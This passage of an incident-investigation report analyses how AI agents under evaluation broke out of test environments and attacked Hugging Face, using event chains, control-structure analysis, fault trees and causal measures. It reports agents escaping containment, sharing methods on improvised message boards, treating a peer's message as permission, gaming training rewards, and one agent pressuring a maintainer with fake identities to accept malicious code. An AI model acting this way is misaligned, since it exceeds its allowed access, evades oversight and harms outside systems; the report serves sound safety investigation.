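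Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, which began two weeks later in evaluations that OpenAI had restarted after removing the agents' message board and much of their access. If the responders had stopped the June run and somebody had restarted it a few days later under the same conditions, the result might have been much the same. Stopping it would have helped mainly if it had led somebody to ask why agents in separate tests were sending each other messages.

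The restart on 7 July passes the but-for test much more easily, since without it these agents would not have been running. But whoever approved it probably had more reason to be confident than the responders of 27 June, because the security team had just rebuilt the service. So the decision with the strongest causal link to the harm may not be the one that deserves the most criticism.

There may have been one more warning before the restart. OpenAI's log records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, less than 12 hours after it came online. OpenAI does not say who made them. Staff may have made them while testing the repair, in which case the failures were reassuring. If agents made them, the agents were already looking for a new way out the day before the evaluations resumed. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could probably settle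 this quickly.

### System, context and cognitive error

Once the events are in order, sorting them by cause helps show what kind of fix each one needs. Ezell and colleagues distinguish three groups of causes: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training, the system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). Cognitive errors can be failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. These terms describe visible faults in an agent's behaviour and do not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

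Several system factors plausibly contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment. In one run, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for this. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward. The system prompt and scaffolding may also have contributed. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and scaffolding.

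The contextual factors include the impossible tasks, the shared credential, the package service with its route to the internet, and the messages from other agents. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents with larger reasoning budgets used the message board more often.

Some agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject their answers, which was an error of understanding. The belief came from the published paper and code for ExploitGym, in which a right answer counts only if the agent found it in the intended way. OpenAI's own version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores. The agent that resumed its attack after another agent posted "GO" made an error of decision-making, because it treated a peer's message as permission.

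The categories overlap. The message board was part of the context for an agent that found it, but it existed because training had produced agents inclined to write on it. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and suggest choosing whichever category points to a useful fix. Here both do, since OpenAI can block improvised message boards and also train agents to distrust instructions they find there.

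A bigger limitation is that the decisions of 27 June and 7 July don't fit any of the three categories. Ezell and colleagues modelled their framework partly on an aviation scheme that has separate levels for supervision and organisational influence, but theirs has no equivalent for the people overseeing an agent. An investigator who used it alone could produce a thorough account of the agents' behaviour and never ask why nobody stopped them. A fourth category for oversight would be easy to add.

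### How a chain can mislead

The starting date strongly affects who looks responsible. Early press accounts began in July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relayed a Reuters timeline in which the agents first tried to escape on 9 July. A chain of events that starts there mostly involves inventive agents and flawed software. Starting on 8 May brings in the people who gave an agent an impossible task, while starting on 27 June makes the on-call staff central.

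Starting the chain of events even earlier shifts attention to OpenAI's executives. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives, months before the intrusion, that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026) concluded in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI should replace its management.

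The warning belongs in the chain only if better monitoring would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, which is some evidence that better monitoring would have prevented it. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour while reviewing the incident, so a monitor installed in the spring might not have worked as well. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the responders had an alert but let the run continue.

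Benner begins the chain of events at the first disturbance that knocked a stable process off course. Johnson doubts that every system has such a stable state, and a frontier developer's research environment probably does not. OpenAI was training new models every few weeks, and each could do things that earlier ones could not. Investigators could reasonably begin instead with the earliest decision that somebody could realistically have made differently, and explain why the chart starts there.

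Investigators who work backwards also have to stop somewhere, and often stop at the limit of their own authority. Johnson mentions hospital reporting schemes that cover a single department and explicitly exclude failures higher up in management. OpenAI's technical report similarly leaves the company's handling of early warnings to a separate review.

Hindsight makes early signals look clearer than they were. The on-call staff on 27 June were looking at a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to attack things, so some probing of the network may not have seemed alarming. The Decoder also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and that they produced more data than staff could always keep up with. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many had turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI has not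 published these figures. Even so, the staff had evidence that agents were using a shared service in ways nobody had approved, and they could have recognised that as a problem without knowing about Hugging Face.

OpenAI's wording shows how hard it is to judge these signals. Its technical report says that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account it published the same day says "should have". Showing that an earlier response was possible doesn't establish that staff ought to have made it, so an investigator would need to justify the two claims separately.

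Another form of hindsight is to assume that a whole company knew whatever anyone in it knew. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet, but OpenAI's report attributes this knowledge only to an internal team. Benner's rows help here if the investigator splits the company into several actors. If OpenAI has only one row, the chart does not show that the information failed to reach the people who needed it.

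A single line of events also hides feedback. Agents posted useful discoveries on the message board, which gave others a reason to visit it, and some of those visitors posted more discoveries. Training may have worked similarly, with agents that found a shortcut earning rewards and becoming more likely to look for shortcuts in later tasks. On a chart, each of these loops appears as a row of similar events joined by arrows. Even if every arrow is correct, the reader will not easily see that each event made similar events more likely, or that the loop would have been much easier to interrupt early than late.

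### Leveson's objection and her alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies system safety, argues that the main weakness is the event chain itself. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she discusses the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. One chain begins with a worker washing out pipes without inserting a disc to keep water out of a storage tank, and ends with the gas cloud. This chain omits the fact that the plant's refrigeration unit and other protective equipment were out of service. An investigator who relied on it might recommend retraining the worker, which would leave the plant almost as dangerous as before.

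Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations act as controllers that enforce constraints on a system, such as "agents under test must not reach other companies' computers". A controller needs a way to intervene, feedback about what is happening and a reasonably accurate picture of the process it controls. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, for example because feedback never arrives or the controller's picture is out of date.

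CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory, applies this model to past accidents. The investigator establishes what happened and draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive. The investigator then asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time, and looks for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or deadline pressure.

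Defenders of timelines can reply that CAST needs one too. Its first stage includes a record of the events, and an investigator who finds that leaders lacked some information on 5 July needs to know who had it by then. Investigators using CAST must also still decide where to stop, since they can extend a control structure from the on-call staff up to the board, the regulator and the legislature. CAST requires much more information about the organisation than a timeline does, and outsiders rarely have it. It makes sense to draw the chain first and use it to decide which controllers to examine.

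In the Hugging Face case, a control-structure analysis would begin with what the on-call staff could do on 27 June. They had feedback, and they could at least recommend stopping the run. OpenAI does not say why they advised against it. They may have believed that the test environment would hold, or been unsure whether they had the authority to halt another team's work. A chain of events would record the same decision either way, but better training would help only with the first problem. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that authority was part of the problem.

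The leaders who handled the outage had an inaccurate picture of the process. They saw a compromised service and repaired it competently. If they had known about the message board, they might have seen that agents were also passing methods to one another, which fixing one weakness would not stop. An analyst using CAST would ask how a warning from the May team or the June responders should have reached the leaders, and whether any route for it existed.

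The restart on 7 July also raises the question of how often anyone reassessed the risk. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of the test. He thinks developers should reassess a long-running task whenever the agent acquires new capabilities. By that standard, both the administrator access of 26 June and the outage called for a fresh decision about whether to continue.

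Finally, people have to be able to intervene fast enough to control the process. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation, and in that time agents broke out of a container and created an administrator account. That is a large part of the 13 hours that other agents had taken to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being paged.

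## Building a fault tree and dividing causes among organisations

A fault tree sets out every combination of failures that, as far as the investigator can tell, could have led to the same harm, whereas an event chain records how one incident happened. The tree makes it easier to see which safeguards mattered and which organisations could have kept them working. According to *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide for AI developers from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, Bell Laboratories introduced the method in 1962 to assess a missile launch control system, and Boeing began using it to design civil aircraft in 1966.

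### Gates, basic events and cut sets

A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event. The analyst breaks it down into the failures that could produce it, then breaks those down in turn. AND gates and OR gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event directly below it occurs, while any one of them is enough under an OR gate. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

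In an invented example, a developer runs an agent in a closed test environment. The top event, T, is that the agent harms an outside system. For this to happen, the agent must try to leave, something must let it out, and staff must ignore the alert that the attempt sets off. Either a flaw in a supplier's software or a mistake in the developer's own network rule could let it out.

| Basic event | Meaning | Probability per run |
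|---|---|---|
| A | The agent tries to leave its test environment | 0.02 |
| B | The supplier's software has a flaw that lets the agent out | 0.01 |
| C | The developer's network rule wrongly lets the agent out | 0.005 |
| D | Staff ignore the alert | 0.2 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real system. In symbols, the tree is:

T = A AND (B OR C) AND D

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to produce the top event. All four events together form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because T would still occur without B or without C. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst multiplies out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra:

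T = (A AND B AND D) OR (A AND C AND D)

So the minimal cut sets are {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. They are minimal because removing any event from either set leaves too few to cause the harm. Both sets contain three events, so the harm requires at least three failures.

Events A and D appear in both sets. Johnson's *Causal Analysis* describes a convention that defines the root causes as the basic events common to every minimal cut set. This works reasonably well here, since preventing either A or D would block every route in the tree. But correcting B and C together would also block every route, and the convention counts neither as a root cause. It can also produce several root causes, as it does here, or none if the cut sets have no event in common.

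### What the probabilities add

Assume that the four events are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another. The probability of each cut set is then the product of its members' probabilities:

P(A, B and D) = 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00004

P(A, C and D) = 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.00002

Adding these gives 0.00006, which is slightly too high because it counts the runs with both B and C twice. The exact probability that at least one of B and C occurs is 0.01 + 0.005 − 0.00005, or 0.01495. Multiplying this by 0.02 and 0.2 gives P(T) = 0.0000598, or about one run in 17,000.

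Once the harm has happened, the investigator can work backwards to estimate which hole the agent probably had available. If T occurred, both A and D must have occurred. The chance that B was present is then P(A, B and D) divided by P(T), which is about 67%. The same calculation for C gives about 33%. The two figures add up to slightly more than 100% because both holes were present in about 0.3% of such incidents.

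The probabilities of A and D cancel out of this division, so an investigator can decide to check the supplier's software first without knowing how often agents try to escape or how often staff ignore alerts. This helps because the frequency of escape attempts is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate.

The tree also helps compare repairs. Fixing the supplier's flaw would reduce the risk by about two thirds, and fixing the network rule by about one third. Halving the proportion of alerts that staff ignore would halve the risk and also give some protection against routes the analyst has not thought of.

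However, a probability "per run" is misleading for an event such as B, because a software flaw is present in every run until somebody fixes it. If the flaw is present, the chance of harm in each run is at least 0.02 × 0.2, or one in 250, and a developer that launches 50,000 runs should expect about 200 incidents. If neither B nor C is present, the developer should expect none. The average of one in 17,000 may be correct across many developers without being close to the rate for any one of them.

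The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. If many agents are trying to leave, staff may receive hundreds of alerts and ignore more of them, so A would make D more likely. A single fault may also disable several safeguards at once (a common-cause failure). Either would make the true risk higher than the product.

### From what could happen to what did

After an incident, the investigator replaces the probabilities with findings. Suppose the logs show that A, B and D occurred and that the network rule was sound. Then one minimal cut set, {A, B, D}, has occurred in full, and each of its members passes the but-for test. Without the supplier's flaw, for example, the agent would have stayed inside.

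Suppose that all four events occurred. If the supplier's software had been sound, the network rule would still have let the agent out, so B fails the but-for test. C fails it too, because the software flaw would have let the agent out even if the network rule had been correct. An investigator who relied on this test alone would conclude that neither hole caused the escape, although the agent could not have escaped without at least one of them. The supplier and the developer's network team could each point to the other's mistake as proof that their own made no difference.

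Johnson could set aside a substitute that never came into play, but here both failures really occurred.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causality" that handles such cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains that the definition lets an investigator imagine changing some of the other circumstances before applying the but-for test. If the network rule had been correct, the escape would have depended on the supplier's flaw, so B is an actual cause, and C is one by the same reasoning.

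Without some limits, this method would make almost anything a cause. The candidate event and the outcome must both have happened. The outcome must still occur under the imagined change as long as the candidate is present, and the cause must not include anything unnecessary. Halpern and Pearl have revised these conditions, and the three main versions are known as original, updated and modified.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) works out what each version means in a fault tree. It proves that, under the original and updated versions, if all the events in a minimal cut set occurred, each of them is an actual cause of the top event. If no event in the tree feeds into more than one gate, as in the invented tree, a basic event is a cause only if it belongs to such a cut set. An investigator can therefore read the causes from the cut sets. The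 causes are A, B and D if the network rule was sound, and all four events if it was not.

The modified version lets the investigator hold other events fixed only as they actually were, which rules out imagining a correct network rule. Caltais and colleagues prove that the causes are then the smallest sets of failures whose absence would have prevented the top event. When all four events are present, A and D are each a cause, and B and C together form one joint cause. This version is probably more useful for planning repairs, because removing any one of these causes would have prevented the top event. The original version is better for identifying everyone who contributed, because it treats the supplier's flaw and the developer's mistake as separate causes.

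The modified version has another advantage where organisations disagree. Caltais and colleagues show that, under the original version, two trees with identical cut sets can produce different causes. Their example is a canal lock in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring a virtual doorbell when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator miss the fish. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is watching. On a tree that follows this description directly, the public's lapse is not a cause. An analyst can redraw the tree so that the lock stays shut if either the electricity or the public fails, and either the electricity or the operator fails. The two trees are logically equivalent, but the public's lapse is a cause on the second.

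An organisation that draws the tree could therefore change who appears among the causes without changing any cut set. The updated version removes this problem in this example but not in every other example. The modified version avoids it completely because it depends only on which combinations of failures produce the top event. Its causes are also quick to check, according to the paper's theorem on computing time. The paper's introduction attributes this advantage to the updated version, apparently by mistake.

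None of these versions can correct for a tree that omits the decisive fact. Suppose the logs show that the supplier's flaw and the faulty network rule both existed, but that the agent escaped through the flaw and never used the rule. Most people would say that the flaw caused the escape and the rule did not. The tree cannot show this, because event C is only that the rule was wrong. Halpern says that when one potential cause acts before another, the model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome, such as the side from which a bullet entered in a shooting. Here the investigator would have to add an event for each route the agent might have taken, and would need the logs to tell which one it took.

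### Degree of responsibility

An all-or-nothing definition of cause does not distinguish a failure that was decisive from one that had a backup. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), propose a score for this purpose. The degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome is:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to be different before the outcome depended on that event alone. An event that is not a cause scores 0. The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

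With all four events of the fault tree present, the scores are:

- A scores 1, because without the attempt to leave there would have been no harm, whatever else was true.
- D scores 1 for the same reason.
- B scores 1/2. One other fact, the faulty network rule, would have to be different before the harm depended on B, so k is 1.
- C scores 1/2, because one other fact, the supplier's flaw, would have to be different.

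If the network rule had been sound, B would score 1 and C 0. The supplier's score therefore depends partly on whether the developer also made a mistake.

The scores become less certain if the agent used only the supplier's flaw. Once the investigator has added the agent's route to the model, C scores 0. B scores 1 if it is reasonable to imagine that the agent, finding no flaw, would have left the faulty rule alone. B scores 1/2 if that scenario is unreasonable because a persistent agent would obviously have found the rule instead. The model does not show which score is right, so someone has to find out how hard the agent would have looked.

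Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to individual players better than a simple but-for model did. Halpern mentions later work suggesting that people also consider how many different changes would make an event decisive. He calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes be closer to our intuitions. The two formulas agree when k is 0 or 1, so the choice makes no difference to the invented example. With three holes instead of two, each hole would score 1/3 on the original formula and 1/4 on the alternative.

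### Which organisation could have prevented what

Labelling each basic event with the organisations that could have prevented it turns the tree into a rough map of who should change something.

| Event | Who could have prevented it | How | Score if all four occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer, or an outside evaluator if it set the task | Train the agent to respect limits, and avoid impossible tasks | 1 |
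| B | The supplier | Test the software and fix the flaw | 1/2 |
| C | The developer, or a cloud provider if it manages the network | Have a second person check the rule | 1/2 |
| D | Whoever receives the alerts | Stop the run and investigate | 1 |

Percentages calculated from these scores depend heavily on how the analyst drew the tree. The scores add up to 3, so if the developer was responsible for A, C and D, its share would be 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, and the supplier's would be 17%. Suppose the analyst splits D into two events that both had to occur: the person on duty did not act, and nobody forwarded the alert to a manager. Each of these scores 1, so the total rises to 4 and the supplier's share falls to 12.5%, even though the supplier's conduct is the same.

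Grouping events has an even larger effect. Halpern discusses an election in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. The second voter scores 1/2 if the first can split the eight votes, but 0 if the first must cast them as a block, because the block decides the election by itself. Similarly, if the analyst treats the developer's failures A, C and D as separate events, the supplier's flaw scores 1/2. If the analyst replaces them with a single event, "the developer ran a badly controlled test", that event is enough to cause the harm and the supplier's flaw scores 0. A developer would therefore have reason to prefer the first tree, and a supplier the second.

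The scores can also fall as the number of careless organisations rises. If a second supplier had left a third hole, each of the three would score only 1/3. A regulator that set penalties by these scores would penalise each company less because the others had also made mistakes.

Victims can score highly too. The tree leaves out the condition of the outside system, but the agent might have been able to harm that system only because it had a weakness. Adding that weakness as a fifth event under the AND gate would give it a score of 1, the same as the developer's failure to act on the alert and twice the supplier's score. The score is useful to the victim, which may want to fix the weakness, but it does not mean that the victim deserves twice as much blame as the supplier. The same caution applies to Hugging Face, whose handling of datasets was one of the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents exploited.

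Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, both of which matter to moral responsibility. Their separate measure, degree of blame, accounts for what a person knew by averaging the person's degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible before acting. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live round, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

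This measure helps us judge the staff who ignored the alert. Suppose they knew from the alert that the agent was trying to leave, and they also knew the probabilities in the table. Ignoring the alert would lead to harm only if B or C was present, so their degree of blame is about 0.015, even though event D scores 1 after the harm has happened. If somebody had told them about the supplier's flaw the day before, they would have known that ignoring the alert would lead to harm, and their degree of blame would be 1. If the warning was unread in their inbox, their degree of blame depends on whether we use what they knew or what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern's definition works with either, so we have to argue about which is appropriate.

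### Legal tests of causation

Courts and legal scholars also deal with outcomes that have more than one sufficient cause. A leading proposal is the NESS test, which Hart and Honoré first described and Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of events that actually occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome. The supplier's flaw (B) passes because {A, B, D} was sufficient and {A, D} alone would not have been. The network rule passes as part of {A, C, D}. In the invented example, the test therefore gives the same causes as the minimal cut sets that occurred.

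Halpern objects that supporters of the NESS test have never properly defined "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set, yet the shot killed her. A fault tree partly answers the objection, because its gates state exactly which sets are sufficient. But it can lead to the same mistake. If the agent left through the supplier's flaw, {A, C, D} can still look sufficient even though the agent did not leave that way.

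A later act can also change the result. Halpern gives the example of Anne, who carelessly spills petrol. If Bob then carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire, but if he throws the cigarette in to start a fire, the law does not treat Anne as having caused it. A supplier might argue that the agent's attempt to leave was a deliberate act of this kind. It isn't clear how far a court would accept this argument about software. Even if it did, attention would probably turn to the developer that trained and launched the agent.

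The law also compares conduct with a standard, which a fault tree does not do. Halpern notes that a seat belt that falls short of the legal standard may count as a cause of a death, but if a belt that met the standard breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the circumstances. Both belts could have the same place and score in a fault tree. To hold the supplier liable for B, a court would normally need to know what care the supplier should have taken, which the tree does not show.

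### Drafting causes with language models

Building a fault tree takes time, and there are far more reports of AI incidents than people trained to analyse them. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed giving language models reports of past incidents and having them infer possible causes, using root cause analysis tools from other areas of engineering. He demonstrated the method and concluded that it could be a scalable way to collect information about the causes of incidents, perhaps including imagined future ones, provided that users keep its shortcomings in mind.

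This is a modest result from Mylius's four-week course project. It suggests that a model can produce candidates for the basic events of a tree, but it does not show that they are the real causes. Showing that would require comparing them with the findings of full investigations, and few of those exist for AI incidents. A model also has only the facts in the report it is given. A model given Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July might well have repeated the company's mistaken guesses about the intruder.

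The gates are another source of error. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes a test in which Microsoft's Copilot was asked for the fault tree of a system with three components, any two of which are enough to keep it working. Such a system fails if any two components fail, so it has three minimal cut sets. Copilot's tree looked plausible but left out one of them, the case in which the second and third components fail together. If each component fails independently with probability 0.01, the true chance of failure is about 0.0003, and Copilot's tree gives about 0.0002.

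Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a current one would probably get this question right. The error is still instructive because it is easy to miss. Everything the draft included was correct, so a reviewer who checked each line would have found nothing wrong. A better approach is to derive the cut sets from the system description first and then compare them with the draft.

*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) recommends a more limited role for the model, in which it suggests further causes for the human analyst to consider and the analyst stays in charge of the tree. This seems sensible, because a bad suggestion does little harm once the analyst has rejected it, whereas a missing branch in a finished tree may go unnoticed.

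### When the method breaks down

Human analysts can miss branches too. Suppose the test environment had a third hole that nobody knew about, with a probability of 0.01. The true chance of harm would then be about 0.0001 per run instead of 0.00006, and the chance that the supplier's flaw was present in a given incident would be 40% instead of 67%. An omission like this invalidates any claim that fixing B and C will prevent a recurrence. OpenAI's repair of its package service in July failed in this way. The omission affects findings about A and D much less, because preventing either would also have blocked the unknown route. It also doesn't undermine a finding that the agent got out through the supplier's flaw, if the logs show that it did.

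Investigators will often lack good estimates of the probabilities. They can still find the cut sets, the actual causes and the degrees of responsibility, which do not depend on the probabilities, but they cannot rely on the 67% figure. If the probability of C stays at 0.005 and that of B could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1, the chance that B was present given T could be anywhere between 17% and 96%. A developer can measure some frequencies, such as how often agents try to leave, by repeating runs, but the results may not carry over to a new model or a different task.

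CSIRO lists poor treatment of time among the drawbacks of fault trees. In the invented example, ignoring the alert contributes to the harm only if the alert arrived early enough for staff to act, and a simple AND gate does not capture this. The analyst can often solve this by rewording an event. "Staff ignore the alert" could become "nobody stops the agent in time", with an OR gate below it joining "no alert arrives in time" and "staff do not act on the alert". The Hugging Face case needs this change because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover the runs that carried out the attack.

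Rewording doesn't help when the explanation is a feedback loop, as it was for the growth of the message board in July. An ordinary fault tree cannot contain a loop. An analyst could draw a separate copy of each event for every hour, but the tree would soon become too large to read. The difficulty of representing time therefore rules out fault trees where the growth of the behaviour is the main thing to explain. CSIRO also points out that trees for large systems become complicated and that each covers only one top event. A full analysis of July would need separate trees for the break-in at Hugging Face, the access to accounts on other services and the loss of control over OpenAI's own machines, which would be laborious but would not rule out the method.

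Fault trees are harder to apply to behaviour that does not result from the failure of any component. The tree treats A like the failure of a part, with a 2% chance of occurring in each run. But an agent may try to leave because it has been trained to persist, has received a task it can't complete, and has found a tool that gives it more access than anyone intended. The training and the tool may both have worked exactly as their designers specified. The analyst can place these conditions under A, but they are not failures in the usual sense, and it is hard to say which combinations are sufficient to cause A, since identical runs can turn out differently.

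Mylius has since moved towards Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method designed for such cases. STPA starts from Leveson's idea that accidents result from inadequate control, so the analyst looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. According to MIT FutureTech, Mylius has worked on applying STPA to frontier AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) covers this at greater length.

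This objection matters little if the investigator wants to know which safeguards should have contained the agent. The investigator can then treat A as a basic event, and the tree will often be the clearest way to present the answer. But if the question is why the agent tried to leave, the objection rules out the tree, because the tree stops at that event and doesn't explain it.

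## Testing whether a suspected cause produced the failure

An event chain or a fault tree explains the evidence an investigator already has, but other explanations may fit the same evidence. When containers sometimes crashed and restarted in the July test, the agents came up with two explanations that fitted the restarts they knew about but failed on new ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents first blamed memory errors, but dropped this idea when others reported restarts with no unusual memory use. One agent then noticed the interval between two waves of restarts and warned others when to expect the next, but no wave came at that time.

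To test a suspected cause, an investigator has to use it to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. There are four main ways to do this for an AI agent.

| Test | Access needed | Result that would count against the suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same situation many times | The same model version, instructions, tools and surroundings | The behaviour never returns, although the suspected cause is present |
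| Remove one factor and rerun | The same, plus control over that factor | The behaviour is just as frequent without the factor |
| Run earlier versions of the model | Saved versions from before and after the suspected change | The earlier versions behave in the same way |
| Trace the behaviour to training data or rewards | Training records and, ideally, the means to retrain the model | Training never rewarded the behaviour, or a model retrained without the suspected examples still shows it |

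A company that uses somebody else's model can often run the first two tests itself, as long as the developer still offers the same version. The other two usually need the developer's cooperation.

### Reruns and removals

An investigator can check a reconstruction by rerunning the situation. If the behaviour never comes back, the investigator has either left out something important or done too few runs. In the July incident, the agents influenced one another, so rerunning a single agent would show very little, and a faithful rerun would need tens of thousands of agents working at once. However, the same conditions produced a message board at least twice in a day during the incident itself, so it was probably not a freak result of one run. One agent set up the main board on 8 July without knowing that other agents had set up a smaller one, by a different method, about five hours earlier.

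Investigators can turn the but-for test into an experiment by removing a factor and rerunning the system. In the Hugging Face case, the closest example is OpenAI's comparison with its production settings, which could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. OpenAI changed the system prompt and the scaffolding together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Running the production prompt with the test scaffolding, and the test prompt with the production scaffolding, would settle this. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report names ChatGPT's scaffolding in one passage and the scaffolding of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The result is reasonable evidence that production settings restrain the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the models were inclined to attack infrastructure.

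The investigator also has to remove the whole factor. Suppose OpenAI reran ExploitGym without the 198 tasks that no model had solved. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators think roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks. Since that is more than 198, either the estimate is too high or models have "solved" some impossible tasks by unintended routes, which OpenAI's scorer did not check for. If agents still set up a message board in the rerun, impossible tasks that were left in might be the reason.

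Sometimes a factor is absent from some runs by chance. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

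In some of the 122 runs, an obvious possible cause of the misbehaviour was a faulty prompt that had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the behaviour doesn't require the faulty prompt. The fault may still have made misbehaviour more likely, and an investigator could test that by comparing the rates of misbehaviour with and without it.

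### Earlier versions and training records

To find out when a model acquired a behaviour, the developer can give the same tasks to versions saved at different points in training. In a similar published analysis, OpenAI searched the records of past training and evaluation runs and found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of the main model's training runs went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

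These trends fit the idea that training made the July behaviour more likely, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison of versions on identical tasks. Models become more capable during training, so a later version may break out more often simply because it is better able to. OpenAI also says it used hindsight to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour. That is sensible for finding examples, but OpenAI would learn more about causes by running the same search on the training of a model that later stayed within its limits. If the same rise appeared there, it would be a poor explanation of the July behaviour.

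The available figures also don't establish whether the two models in the July test differed in how likely they were to join the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% (122 of 1,196) of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the main message board, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol agents may have been less likely to join, or fewer of them may have been running on 11 July. The number of agents that OpenAI launched with each model would help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has kept such figures confidential.

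Reward records provide a more direct link to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent got access to the hidden library, copied it into its answer and received a reward. This shows that training reinforced cheating, but not that the model would have behaved well in July without that reinforcement. The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without rewarding such episodes and repeat the evaluation.

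Retraining a frontier model to test a suspected cause would be extremely expensive. A developer could use a smaller model, but it might not be capable enough to show the behaviour. A cheaper option is to take one saved version of the model, continue its training with and without rewards for cheating, and compare the results. OpenAI could test another of its explanations in the same way. It believes that agents began to improvise message boards because it had trained them to work together through an official collaboration tool. If so, a version trained without the tool should improvise fewer message boards.

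### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a developer makes a fix and then sees no failures in a number of reruns. The developer needs to know how likely that would be if the fix had done nothing. If the failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

A common convention is to keep going until this chance is below 5%, which requires n to be greater than ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is about 8.2%. At that rate, the chance of 35 clean runs is just over 5% and the chance of 36 is 4.6%, so the developer needs 36.

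This figure depends heavily on treating the 122 runs as alike, but they involved seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, of which 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Assumption | Failure rate without a fix | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 runs are alike | 10 in 122 | 36 |
| The developer is testing only Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 13 |
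| The developer is testing only GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 35 | 104 |
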